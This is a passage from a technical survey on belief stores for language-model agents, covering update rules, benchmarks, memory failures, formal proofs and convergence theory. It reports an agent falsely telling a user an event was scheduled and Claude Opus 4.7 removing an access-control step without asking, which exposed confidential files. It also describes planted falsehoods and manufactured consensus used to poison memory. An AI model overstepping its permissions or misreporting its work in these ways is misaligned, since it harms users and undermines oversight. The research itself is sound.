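w × ln((rating if yes + 0.5) / (rating if no + 0.5))

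The weight w is there because search results often repeat one another. With w = 0.35, ratings of 8 and 5 would move a credence from 50% to 54%.

The best version of this method scored 65.7, compared with 70.4 when the language model updated the belief itself and 63.1 when the program ignored the search results. The comparison favored the explicit method, because Murphy chose w to suit these same questions. In one version, the program did best with w set to 0, which means ignoring the ratings. The problem was probably the ratings rather than Bayes' rule. The models seem to have been better at weighing the evidence as a whole than at supplying numbers for a formula.

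### A trained component updates

Designers can also train a component specifically to revise beliefs. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *LProp* for handoffs, in which one agent reads evidence and passes its conclusion to another agent that will see only later evidence. If the message is just "the answer is D, 92%", the second agent can't tell what D's lead over the other answers depended on.

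LProp passes on more than this. For each possible answer, the first agent sends a probability and 64 numbers that summarize the language model's internal activity when it considered that answer. When new evidence arrives, the language model converts it into numbers too. Small networks, trained on questions with known answers, then compute an adjustment c for each possible answer. For yes-or-no questions, the update is

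new probability ∝ old probability × exp(c)

where "∝" means that the program rescales the results to add up to 1. This looks like Bayes' rule with exp(c) in place of the likelihood, but nothing in the training forces c to match a real likelihood. The language model itself doesn't change.

On one mathematics problem, the first agent assigned a probability of 92% to answer D and 5% to the correct answer, B. After the second agent received a worked derivation, the probability of B rose to 77%, then to 87% after a check of the derivation.

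Shi and colleagues also tested simpler handoffs with the same questions and language model, Qwen3-8B. The table shows how many final answers were correct.

| Information passed on | BoolQ (of 1,000) | StrategyQA (of 480) | Mathematics (of 314) | HotpotQA (of 512) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent's answer, never revised | 709 | 313 | 281 | 245 |
| Probabilities only | 781 | 320 | 282 | 242 |
| Short text summary of the evidence | 825 | 352 | 285 | 254 |
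| Full LProp | 840 | 361 | 287 | 263 |

Probabilities alone lose information that the second agent could use. A summary of 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words) recovers most of it, and people can read the summary but can't interpret LProp's 64 numbers. An engineer who wants to inspect the store may therefore prefer the summary despite slightly lower accuracy.

LProp uses about 580 tokens per BoolQ question, compared with about 4,700 for a method in which the model reflects on its uncertainty in writing. However, it needs access to the language model's internal activity, which companies that sell access to their models usually don't provide. It also can't choose an answer that the first agent left off its list.

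*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trains two small language models together, a belief model and a policy model, which correspond to the state estimator and policy that Kaelbling and colleagues described. After each observation, the belief model takes the goal, its previous list of claims and the new observation, and writes a new list in words. It labels each claim confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. The policy model receives the goal, this list and the latest observation, but none of the earlier history.

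The belief model first learns the format from examples that GPT-5.4 mini wrote. Both models then learn by reinforcement. The policy model gets a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. The belief model's reward is the average of four scores, and drops to 0 if the format is wrong:

- **Tracking:** whether the list includes the new facts and drops outdated ones.
- **Correctness:** whether the claims match the true state of the game, with half credit for a true claim with the wrong label.
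- **Diversity:** how evenly the list uses the seven labels.
- **Success:** whether the agent goes on to complete the task.

A larger language model judges tracking and correctness. If an observation contains four new facts, the new list includes three of them, and one of the list's ten claims is out of date, the tracking score is 3/4 × 9/10 = 0.675. The diversity score is harder to justify, because an agent that has seen everything relevant should label every claim "confirmed" and would then score 0.

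Singh and colleagues trained the system on one kind of text adventure and tested it on three. With Qwen3-4B, it completed 79.3% of games on average, against 74.0% for the same model trained to choose actions from the full history. On cooking games, it did worse than that model, completing 69.0% against 75.5%. Average success fell to 65.3% when the belief model could use only the labels "confirmed" and "unknown", and to 56.7% when only the policy model was trained with reinforcement learning. The policy seems to benefit from graded labels and from a belief model that trains alongside it.

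The labels were not well calibrated overall. Singh and colleagues converted them to probabilities and found that the Brier score, where lower is better, improved from 0.40 at the start of a game to 0.28 by step 14. That is still worse than the 0.25 that comes from giving every claim a probability of 50%, although they describe it as better than chance.

Part of the problem probably comes from the conversion, which counts "unknown" as 0%. The belief model's instructions define "unknown" as "no evidence", which is closer to 50%. Claims labelled "unknown" were true 68% of the time early in a game and 54% of the time later, while at least 95% of "confirmed" claims were true. A designer who uses verbal labels should measure how often claims with each label are true and use those frequencies as the credences.

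### Which steps remain neural?

A neural model judges the evidence in all seven designs, so a proof about a solver or formula covers only the "updating" column below. Errors made before the formula receives its input can be large, as in the debates that settled at 0.01 instead of 0.50.

| Design | Extracting statements | Judging evidence | Updating | Acting or answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank | People write the statements | Neural | MaxSAT solver | Program reads the answer from the store |
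| REFLEX | Neural | Neural | MaxSAT solver | Program reads the answer from the solver's result |
| BeliefMem | Neural | Neural | Noisy-OR, with a reset to 0.25 | Neural |
| Bayesian belief layer | People set the question | Neural | Beta update with forgetting | Neural |
| Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster | Neural | Neural | Neural | Neural, with the program averaging five forecasts |
| LProp | Neural for open questions, otherwise a fixed list of answers | Neural | Neural (small trained networks) | Program picks the most probable answer |
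| Agent-BRACE | Neural | Neural | Neural (trained belief model) | Neural |

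## What does a neural agent gain or lose from a belief store?

Most designs that combine a belief store with a neural model did better in their designers' own tests than the systems they were compared with, but those systems differed from them in several ways at once. To measure the belief store's own effect, researchers must change only one part of the system. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* does this with Nous, the memory system that assigns probabilities to a short list of possible values.

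### Nous with and without Bayes' rule

A language model extracts statements from a conversation, each naming a value for some attribute, such as a person's employer. If the list has n values and the statement has reliability r, Nous updates the probability of each value v by Bayes' rule:

new p(v) ∝ L(v) × p(v)

Here L(v) is r for the value the statement names and (1 − r)/(n − 1) for every other value. Suppose Nous assigns 87% to one employer, 8% to a second and 5% to "unknown", and someone then names the second company. Its probability rises from 8% to 95% if r = 0.99, but only to 21% if r = 0.6.

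Beliefs that get no new evidence decay toward uncertainty. After t days,

p after t days = λᵗ × p + (1 − λᵗ)/n

where λ is slightly below 1. With λ = 0.99, the 87% would fall to 53% after a hundred days without news.

The paper tested Nous on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. For 385 of the questions, it compared the full system with versions that each lacked one component. A language model judged whether each answer was correct, and token F1 measured how much the answer's wording overlapped with the reference answer.

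| Version | Judged correct | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full Nous | 69.6 | 36.8 |
| Keeps only the latest value, no Bayes' rule | 72.5 | 36.3 |
| Can't list earlier values | 66.6 | 35.4 |

Bayes' rule made no useful difference. People in LoCoMo mostly state a fact once or replace it with a newer one, and Nous gave every statement the same reliability. With r fixed at 0.99, the update nearly always switches to the latest value, as in the employer example. Listing earlier values helped, mainly on questions that need several of them, such as what someone has painted over the years. The decay never took effect, so these results don't show whether it is useful.

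The next version of Nous estimated r from the wording of each statement, so that "maybe" lowered it and "confirmed" raised it. The paper tested this on 60 invented scenarios with contradictory or outdated statements:

| Scenario | Nous with reliability | Latest value | Language model reading every statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable fact, some false statements | 100% | 42% | 75% |
| Confident and hesitant statements conflict | 100% | 25% | 83% |
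| Clear change | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recent change | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| False statements sound confident, true ones hesitant | 0% | 42% | 17% |

Over the first four rows, Nous averages 100%, the language model 90%, and using the latest value 67%. The percentages fit twelve scenarios per row, so Nous's lead over the language model probably comes from five of the 48 scenarios. In those four rows, the benchmark made confident statements more likely to be true. The result shows that Bayesian updating helps when the agent knows which evidence to trust, but not how often an agent can tell this from real conversations.

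Comparisons between memory systems on LoCoMo also need caution, because scores can depend heavily on the metric. Nous scored 60.0 with the language-model judge and 32.5 on token F1 for the same answers to all 1,540 questions. That 27.5-point gap is about ten times the effect of removing Bayes' rule. Neither score is clearly right, because token F1 penalizes correct paraphrases and the judge may be too lenient. An audit by Penfield Labs found that a judge used to score other memory systems on LoCoMo accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong answers.

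### Memory that does harm

After facts change, an agent with a memory can do worse than an agent without one. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, simulated agents that record which tool works for each kind of task, and then changed which tool works without telling them. They ran similar tests with real files and with users whose preferences changed. These are the success rates after a complete reversal:

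| Memory | Simulated tools | Real files | User preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 30% | 84% |
| Append-only (never retires a record) | 21% | 20% | 14% |
| TEPA | 95% | 95% | 87% |

Suppose an agent retrieves an outdated record with probability ξ and then follows it with probability η. Zhou and colleagues show that memory does harm when ξ × η exceeds the benefit from records that are still correct. In the tool tests, keeping only the latest successful record did no better than append-only memory, because the old record stayed in place until the agent happened to succeed with a new tool.

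TEPA counts the observations for (s) and against (f) each record, and retires the record if (s + 1)/(s + f + 2) falls below 0.3. Under this rule, a record with 100 successes is retired only after 235 conflicting observations. TEPA therefore also retires a record when it has at least three recent outcomes and fewer than 34% of them support it. It keeps retired records in an archive so that the agent can restore one if the old tool starts working again.

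Simple programs chose the actions in these tests, but *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in six language models. In one case, a calendar service renamed its "attendees" field to "guests". An agent that had used the old version wrote "attendees" again, although the current tool definition listed "guests". The service accepted the call and stored an event with no participants, and the agent told the user it had scheduled the event.

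When the documentation didn't explain what a number meant, agents completed 63% of tasks without experience, 100% with valid experience and 23% with outdated experience. Even with complete documentation, agents without experience completed 88–100% of tasks, while those with outdated experience completed 26–49% because they rarely looked anything up before acting. Announcing the change barely helped. Reading back the stored result after each call helped but more than doubled the number of model calls.

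Outdated beliefs can put an agent in danger as well as make it fail its task. In *When Memory Lies* (2026), a GPT-4o agent moved through a simulated world with deadly squares. With an outdated memory of the layout, it succeeded in 14% of runs and died in 74%. With no memory, it succeeded in 29% and died in 28%. Checking each memory entry before use removed most of the harm.

*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) recommends overwriting facts that change, because a search can otherwise return both the old and new values with no dates to tell them apart. But overwriting can lose information the agent still needs. *AMBER* (2026) studied an agent that rewrote its memory at every step. Only 26% of error messages about rejected actions were still in memory two steps later, and the agent repeated each rejected action almost twice on average.

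The agent can avoid both problems by keeping the full record but marking which entries are current. It should probably also leave replaced entries out of the language model's context, because *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) finds that an old memory can affect the answer even when the agent recognizes the newer one.

### When the policy ignores the store

Correcting an entry doesn't change an agent's behavior if its policy doesn't use the entry. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four agent systems with 13 language models. The systems stored raw histories of past tasks, lessons condensed from those histories, or both. Emptying the histories or swapping in irrelevant ones sharply lowered performance on most tasks. Doing the same to the lessons, or even replacing them with meaningless symbols, usually made little difference.

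One of the systems, ReasoningBank, stores only lessons. Removing them lowered its success rate on web tasks, but replacing their content with symbols hardly lowered it. The agent seems to have benefited more from having some text in that position than from the text's meaning. Larger models performed better overall but used the lessons no more faithfully. Zhao and colleagues found that many lessons were too vague to guide an action, and that the models gave more weight to the current task than to anything they retrieved. The models could often answer knowledge questions without the lessons.

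If a policy treats a belief store this way, an engineer could correct the entry "API X is up" and see no change in what the agent does. The store's history would still show how the entry changed, but it wouldn't explain the agent's actions. A designer can check for this by changing one entry, rerunning the same decision and seeing whether the action changes. For the most important entries, ordinary code can read the store directly. For example, it could block a second order while the store lists the first order's outcome as unknown.

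Agents do follow some short notes, even when they shouldn't. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a note after deleting a scratch file. With that note in memory, it later removed an access-control step without asking in all ten runs, which exposed confidential files. The notes in this study came from harmless tasks but seem to have suggested a particular way of acting, whereas many of the lessons Zhao and colleagues studied were generic. So an entry such as "API X rejects orders over 500 units" is more likely to influence the agent than "check the order carefully", though a designer would still have to test this.

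### Do language models update coherently?

A separate update rule could help language models revise their beliefs more accurately. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested models with up to 14 billion parameters and found that all of them updated too little. It used each model's own probabilities to calculate how far a piece of evidence should shift the model's odds between two possibilities, then compared this with the actual shift. The correlation between the two was higher in larger models, reaching 0.74, but in the largest Qwen 2.5 model tested, evidence that should have multiplied the odds by ten multiplied them by only about three on average.

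Newer models estimate probabilities much more accurately when they can reason before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had models identify invented proteins from experimental results. The prompt included the exact probabilities needed for Bayes' rule. Without reasoning, the models gave the right protein at least 30 percentage points less probability than a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, their posteriors were nearly exact.

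In a harder version, the calculation required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized this but made up the simulation's results. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct posterior.

These tests mostly measure calculation, because the prompt supplied the probabilities. An email about possible delays doesn't come with such numbers.

Models are also less consistent across conversations than within one. Suppose an agent gives one team a 60% chance of winning a match and its opponent a 50% chance, with no draws possible. If it bets at those odds, it will pay $1.10 for two bets that together return $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. When Filbry and colleagues asked models related questions in separate conversations, they could construct Dutch books in over half of the cases for almost every model and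 rule of probability. Within one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one case in thirty for Gemma 4. A store that persists between conversations could give the model the same earlier beliefs each time.

### Beliefs and facts

The language model that fills the store must also distinguish what someone believes from what is true. If the supplier writes, "I believe your order has shipped," the agent should record that the supplier believes this, even if its own log shows that the order failed. James Zou and colleagues tested 24 language models on this distinction (Nature Asia, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, 2025). Newer models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's belief when it was false than when it was true, because they tended to correct the user. When a third person held the belief, as in "Mary believes that...",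 the drop was only 1.6%.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, found that accuracy depends heavily on wording. Across ten open-weight models, accuracy was 50 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones after "I vaguely remember", but 14 points higher after "I seriously doubt". With verbs such as "believe" and "think", an instruction not to check the facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81%. The models can apparently do the task but often judge whether the claim is true instead. A designer can reduce such errors by giving the model that instruction and having it name the speaker in every entry.

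### What a separate record adds and costs

*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues for auditing agents' belief changes as well as their outputs. It proposes a record that links each claim to its evidence, the agent's earlier beliefs and the cause of the change, so that someone can find out which source changed a belief and whether the agent should pass the belief on. It also proposes a "Cognitive Firewall" that limits or rejects an update when the evidence is weak and the message is manipulative.

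Such a record is especially useful when agents exchange messages, because it can show that ten agents are all repeating one claim from the supplier. Someone could also arrange the repetition to make the claim look independently confirmed, which Li and colleagues call "manufactured consensus".

Correcting a single belief can noticeably improve an agent's performance. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), one game-playing agent had noted in its memory file that it must build towers by throwing blocks instead of placing them. Erasing that belief significantly raised its score for the tallest tower. If a system keeps the old values, as Nous and TEPA do, an engineer can also undo a mistaken correction.

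An agent mainly loses detail that never gets into the store. With perfect extraction, Nous could answer questions about all 30 facts from a code repository, but with its real extractor it could answer 97%. An agent can lose more when a language model edits existing entries. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a method in which a model keeps, rewrites or deletes the five stored facts most closely related to each new statement. The store no longer returned any version of 13% of the facts, because the model had deleted them in response to statements about other people or things. With another method, the model GLM-4.6 added a cyclist's later team to the store from its own knowledge, although no statement had mentioned it.

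Building a store also costs money. In *Reglos* (2026), turning a 32,000-token history into memory took about 7.5 times that many tokens. If all tokens cost the same, an agent that would otherwise reread the whole history for each question must answer at least eight questions to recover that cost.

Stored numbers can also look more precise than they are. Nous's extractor gave confident statements an average reliability of 0.95 and hesitant ones 0.23, but it mostly sorted statements into those two groups, so the second decimal place contains almost no information about whether a given statement is true.

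### Planted falsehoods

A false statement that might mislead an agent once in a conversation can mislead it for months if it is saved in a belief store. Wording is a poor guide to trust because whoever writes a false statement can make it sound certain. Nous's extractor gave authoritative-sounding false statements an average reliability of 0.96. The source is a better guide because the writer has much less control over whether the statement reached the agent from its own log, a known supplier or an unknown website.

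Nous therefore sets r to the lower of two ratings, one for the source and one for the wording, so confident wording can't raise r above the source's rating. In a simulation where four trusted statements supported a true value, a false value never won, even with up to fifty statements supporting it from a source rated 0.2. When Nous relied on wording alone, one planted statement was enough to change the belief.

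Part of this protection comes from a questionable feature of the formula. When there are two possible values, a claim with r below 0.5 counts as evidence against itself, so fifty planted statements make the agent more certain of the truth. But a true correction from a low-rated source also counts against itself. In the paper's test, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% when true corrections came through a source rated 0.3. If the agent doesn't know whether a source is reliable, the source's claim should leave its belief unchanged, which means r = 0.5 when there are two possible values.

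The protection also fails if a trusted tool passes on text from an untrusted source and the agent records only the tool as the source. To prevent this, the original source's low rating has to stay with the text through every step. The paper recognizes this requirement but doesn't implement it.

A store can fill with falsehoods even when nobody plants them. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) simulates an agent that retrieves some records, answers a question from them and stores its answer as a new record. The store could become 99% false, although nearly all of the false records were the agent's own answers and not deliberate falsehoods. A rule that admitted only statements that most records supported then rejected the correction. An agent should therefore not count its own conclusions as new evidence for the records they came from.

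### Could a stronger model do without a store?

A model with a long context can read the full history, which avoids extraction errors, and a reasoning model can do its own updating. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) found that GPT-5-mini recalled more facts on two benchmarks when it read the full conversation than when it used a memory system that stores extracted facts. The memory system was competitive on a third benchmark, about users' stable traits. The advantage of a long context can be large when an answer requires combining several facts, some of them outdated. *Knowing the Store* (2026) cites results on such questions in which the best long-context model reached 28% accuracy and no memory system exceeded 7%.

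A belief store can save money and improve accuracy. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit calculate that, with a history of 100,000 tokens, the memory system becomes cheaper than reading the full history after about ten turns. After a coding agent improved it, the Reglos memory system answered 60.7% of questions correctly, compared with 55.0% for a model that read the full history. Nous also scored higher, at 100% against 90%, though on a small invented benchmark. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit used GPT-5-mini and Nous used Gemini 2.5 Flash, so either result might differ with today's best models.

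A longer context doesn't by itself solve the problem of outdated beliefs, because it doesn't give an agent the reason it needs to doubt what it did before. In Xu and colleagues' main experiment, the agents copied their old calls even though their earlier task was in the same conversation and they could find the current documentation with one search.

Filbry and colleagues argue that reasoning models may no longer need the strict controls that BED-LLM places on belief updates, because models that did the full update themselves performed about as well. They still recommend an explicit belief state, so that beliefs stay coherent across conversations and people can inspect them. The model would update the beliefs and the store would keep the results. An engineer could still check any program the model wrote to calculate the updates.

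## What can be proved about the store and its update rule?

The easiest thing to prove about an update rule is that the program computes what its designer defined, because this proof requires no assumptions about the world. Proving that an agent's beliefs approach the truth as observations come in does require such assumptions. Beliefs about mathematics need a separate theory, because an agent can improve them just by thinking for longer.

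### Does the code match its definition?

The ordering agent tracks API X's success rate by adding one to a count after each call, and a few lines of algebra show that this is what Bayes' rule requires. A program that revises flat statements is harder to verify, because the AGM postulates, which set conditions on how an agent should revise them, refer to everything that follows from the agent's beliefs.

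A proof on paper can contain a mistake that every reader misses. A proof assistant, such as Isabelle or Coq, is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from stated definitions and rules. *Belief Revision Theory* (Fouillard, Taha and colleagues, 2021) uses Isabelle to check the theorems in the 1985 paper that introduced AGM. *ZX-Calculus* (Chen, 2026) proves that a revision algorithm satisfies all eight postulates and checks part of the work in Coq. *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) argues that Kumiho, a working memory system for language-model agents, satisfies the basic postulates.

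| Work | Checked by a proof assistant | Argued only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Fouillard and colleagues | All theorems in the 1985 paper | None |
| Chen | Success and Inclusion | The other six postulates |
| Park | None | Success, Inclusion, Vacuity, Consistency, Extensionality and two postulates for belief bases |

In their Isabelle proofs, Fouillard and colleagues explicitly assume that adding premises never removes a conclusion, that every premise follows from itself, and that drawing conclusions from conclusions gives nothing new. Some theorems also need the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not". Others need compactness, meaning that whatever follows from an infinite set of statements follows from some finite part of it. Compactness ensures that AGM contraction has subsets of beliefs to select from, unless the unwanted statement is a logical truth. These theorems are about AGM's definitions,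 not about any program. They concern infinite belief sets, which Almeida and Casals consider infeasible for real agents to compute with.

Chen allows only finitely many statements, so that an algorithm can do the contraction. The Coq files contain 34 complete proofs and seven gaps. Chen lists the gaps, which include Consistency, Extensionality and the two postulates about learning p and q together.

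At least one gap can't be filled without a different proof. Chen's argument for the last postulate depends on a lemma that makes "p or q" exactly as entrenched as the more entrenched of p and q. If q is "not p", then "p or q" is a logical truth, which an agent never gives up, so the lemma makes either p or "not p" just as permanent. An agent that believed API X was up could never stop believing it. The postulate does hold for standard entrenchment-based revision.

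Chen's worked example also departs from the algorithm. As written, the algorithm deletes a belief if the unwanted statement would still follow without it. In the example, a network-security monitor learns that its logs are forged. The algorithm would delete all four of the monitor's listed beliefs, but Chen deletes only the belief that the logs can be trusted.

Kumiho stores beliefs in numbered versions of an item and never alters a version. To revise a belief, it writes a new version, links it to the old one, and moves a tag that marks the current version. Success is easy to prove, because the new version contains the new belief and the tag points to that version.

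Some of Park's other proofs fail. Park proves Consistency by treating stored statements as logically independent, so no two can contradict each other. If a user's favorite color changes from blue to black, "black" therefore doesn't conflict with "blue", and Vacuity requires the agent to keep both. Kumiho drops "blue", which is sensible but violates Vacuity in Park's logic. A rule that people have only one favorite color would remove the violation, but Park would then need a new proof of Consistency.

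Relevance is the postulate that protects the price list when the agent gives up "API X is up". It fails if one version contains both, because Kumiho removes the whole version, even though the prices didn't help imply that API X was up. Storing one belief per item, which Kumiho allows, avoids this problem. Kumiho also doesn't look for other beliefs that jointly imply the unwanted statement, so it can give up "orders go through" while keeping "the network is up" and "if the network is up, orders go through". Park accepts this limitation to keep contraction fast.

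Kumiho passed all 49 of Park's automated tests, but tests cover only particular cases. In addition, the postulates apply only to what the store holds, not to what the agent retrieves from it. In the deployed system, a search for the user's favorite color returned both versions and ranked blue above black.

Machine-checked proofs used to take too much work for most software. The proof that the seL4 operating-system kernel matches its specification, finished in 2009, took about twenty person-years for 8,700 lines of C. As of late 2026, AI models can do much of this work because they can write long machine-checked proofs. The model doesn't have to be reliable, because the proof assistant checks every step and would reject any proof of Chen's lemma. But people still have to check the definitions. For example, a model could correctly prove that Kumiho satisfies Consistency in a logic where blue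 and black are compatible, but the proof would guarantee very little.

### Do beliefs converge on the truth?

The mathematician Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that a Bayesian agent should expect to find the truth. Suppose observations are independent and each hypothesis predicts a different distribution of them, as when calls to API X succeed at an unknown rate θ. Then, under mild technical conditions, the agent assigns probability 1 to its posterior eventually concentrating on the true hypothesis.

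The proof has two main steps. First, the share of successes in an infinite record of calls settles at θ, so the whole record would be enough to determine θ. Second, an agent can't expect its credence to rise or fall on average, because it would have changed that credence already. A credence with this property must eventually settle at the value the agent would hold after seeing the whole record. For the statement "θ is above 0.9", that value is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

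The theorem's "probability 1" is measured by the agent's own prior, so the theorem allows exceptions to which that prior gives probability 0. Suppose the agent considers only two success rates, 95% and 80%, and the true rate is 95%. Each success multiplies the odds on 95% by 0.95/0.80, and each failure multiplies them by 0.05/0.20. On average, the log odds rise by 0.136 bits per call. If the agent starts with a one-in-a-million credence in 95%, it needs about 20 bits, or roughly 147 calls, to reach even odds. If it starts with zero credence in 95%, that credence stays at zero however many calls it makes.

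With infinitely many possible outcomes, a prior can fail even if it doesn't rule out the truth. In 1963, the statistician David Freedman constructed a prior that gives some probability to hypotheses arbitrarily close to the truth, yet leads the agent to converge on a wrong answer.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related theorem about predictions in 1962, which doesn't require independent observations. Let P be an agent's probabilities for everything it might ever observe, and let Q be either another agent's probabilities or the true chances. If every event with probability 0 under P also has probability 0 under Q, then with Q-probability 1

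largest gap between P(A | first n observations) and Q(A | first n observations) → 0

where A ranges over all future events. To see why, divide the probability that Q gave to the observations so far by the probability that P gave them. With Q-probability 1, this ratio settles at some positive number. Once it has nearly stopped moving, P and Q must be giving almost the same probabilities to whatever comes next.

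For example, after eighteen successes in twenty calls, an agent with a flat prior put API X's success rate at 0.86, while one that trusted the supplier's figure put it at 0.94. After 1,800 successes in 2,000 calls, their estimates would be 0.900 and 0.902. But if both assume that calls are independent when outages come in runs, they will converge on the same poor forecasts.

The condition on P can fail even when the agent has a flat prior. If the true rate is exactly 0.9, the long-run share of successes is certain to be 0.9, but the agent gives that exact value probability 0. The theorem then doesn't apply to the agent and the true chances, although the agent's forecasts for the next hundred calls still approach the right ones.

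Neither theorem gives a time limit. But if the agent's prior gives the true process a positive probability w, the agent's total surprise will never exceed that of someone who knew the true process by more than log₂(1/w) bits. With w = 1/1,000, that is about 10 bits.

### Can an agent have good beliefs about mathematics?

Suppose the ordering agent must determine whether the cheapest way to split an order among forty suppliers costs less than $10,000. The answer follows from prices it already has, so the laws of probability require it to be certain of the answer before doing the calculation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If it is, a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of this as of 1 + 1 = 2.

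Their alternative treats the agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so at a probability of 50%, anyone can buy or sell a share for 50 cents. A separate program publishes proved theorems over a series of days. A trader is a strategy that can be computed in polynomial time, which means the computation time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. A trader exploits the agent's prices if its possible losses are limited but its possible profits grow without bound. An agent is a logical inductor if no trader can exploit its prices.

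For example, suppose the agent keeps pricing a certain kind of claim at 50 cents and 80% of these claims turn out to be true. A trader that buys shares in these claims makes an average of 30 cents on each share. If it limits its stakes, its losses can stay bounded while its profits grow forever. A logical inductor's prices must therefore eventually change.

This criterion implies many others. In the limit, the agent's probabilities are coherent, so theorems get probability 1, contradictions get 0, and if p implies q then p is never more probable than q. The agent also learns patterns before it can prove them. For example, if the late digits of π are hard to predict, it eventually assigns about 10% probability to each claim that a particular late digit is a 7.

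Calibration also holds in the limit. Among claims priced near 80%, the share that are true can't settle away from 80%. Under the basic theorem, the share may still keep drifting away from 80% and coming back, but Garrabrant and colleagues rule this out when the agent learns enough of the answers in time.

"Logical Induction" also shows that a logical inductor exists. Given any trader, the paper's algorithm can find prices at which that trader doesn't buy or sell. Each day, the algorithm combines a larger number of traders into one and sets prices at which the combined trader makes no trades.

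However, the guarantees put no useful limit on how long the probabilities take to become reasonable. Changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether the criterion is met, so a logical inductor could give absurd probabilities for its first billion days. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the convergence bounds as poor and the algorithm as "ultimately impractical". The algorithm also doesn't select which questions to work on, so it might not get to the forty suppliers before the order is due.

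Some goals are impossible even with unlimited time. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can be coherent in the limit and also become certain of every true general law, such as "every even number has property F", even if it eventually checks every case.

### How much computation does an exact update need?

Bayes' rule is easy to apply to three assumptions but can be very hard to apply to hundreds. In 1990, Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference is NP-hard in Bayesian networks, which record which beliefs depend directly on others. Every known method for NP-hard problems takes exponential time in the worst case. The proof translates a logical puzzle into a network. Each yes-or-no variable becomes a fair coin flip, and a final entry is true when the flips satisfy all the puzzle's conditions. That entry has a probability above 0 only if the puzzle has a solution, so a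 program that could always calculate the probability could determine whether any such puzzle has a solution.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that, once the agent conditions on evidence, approximating the answer with a guaranteed error bound is also NP-hard for any fixed bound below one half.

Revising flat statements can be harder still. Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob showed in 1992 that, for many standard methods, deciding whether a statement survives a revision is in a class of problems believed to be harder than NP. The program may have to consider every minimal way of restoring consistency, and checking even one of them can be difficult. Chen's algorithm may need a truth table with 2ⁿ rows, for n basic statements, just to check whether one statement follows from others.

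These are worst cases, and designers can often avoid them. Exact inference is fast when no two entries in a network are connected by more than one path and each entry depends directly on only a few others. The solver in REFLEX also handled graphs of over 350 nodes without trouble.

### What does approximation do to the guarantees?

An engineer can still prove that an approximate program matches its definition, but the definition has to include the allowed error. If the agent estimates a probability by simulating independent cases and counting how often the event occurs, about 18,000 cases are enough to get within one percentage point 95% of the time. But 18,000 cases will probably contain no examples of a fault with a one-in-a-million chance. If the agent then records the fault's probability as 0, it can never learn that the fault has occurred.

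Discarding improbable hypotheses can break Doob's guarantee even if the original prior was fine. An agent that keeps only its hundred most probable hypotheses may discard the true one after a few unlucky observations. It should therefore reserve some probability and be able to restore discarded hypotheses.

Small errors can also add up. Suppose that rounding or a poor estimate favors the wrong hypothesis by 1%, or 0.014 bits, at every update. When the agent compares success rates of 95% and 80%, each call provides 0.136 bits of evidence for the truth on average, so the agent still settles on the correct rate. But when it compares 95% with 94%, each call provides only 0.0014 bits. The error is then about ten times larger than the evidence, so the agent becomes certain of the wrong rate.

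For logical revision, a designer might give the solver a time limit. The agent can still add every new statement, so Success holds, but it may miss a contradiction and violate Consistency. A usable version of logical induction could defend against a short list of traders, but its guarantee would then cover only the patterns those traders detect.

The guarantees for adaptive conformal intervals and for betting against a belief are less affected by approximation. The first holds for any prediction program, and the second holds for any fair bet that the agent places before it sees the outcome.

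### Every postulate satisfied, every entry false

An agent can revise its beliefs exactly as the AGM postulates require and still be wrong about everything. Full-meet revision satisfies all eight postulates, and an agent using it responds to any contradiction by dropping all its beliefs except the new one. Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)*, prove that a version of full-meet revision for several agents with beliefs about one another's beliefs satisfies generalized forms of the postulates.

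Suppose a box of bolts costs $4 and API X is up, but the ordering agent believes that the box costs $5 and API X is down. A faulty data feed reports a price of $6. This contradicts the agent's old price, so the agent drops both beliefs and believes only that the box costs $6. The feed then reports that API X is down, which contradicts nothing, so the agent adds that too. Both entries are false again, though some true statements follow from them, such as "the box doesn't cost $5". The entries can stay false for as long as the feed is faulty, because no postulate requires a report to be true, and Success requires the agent to believe every report.

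## What can be proved about how the agent acts?

Even an agent whose beliefs are all true can do harm, so a proof that it acts safely must also cover the effects of its actions. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a general design for AI systems that come with such proofs, called guaranteed safe AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, list its three components:

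- **World model:** a description of how the world works, which may be a probability distribution over many hypotheses.
- **Safety specification:** a statement of which outcomes are unacceptable.
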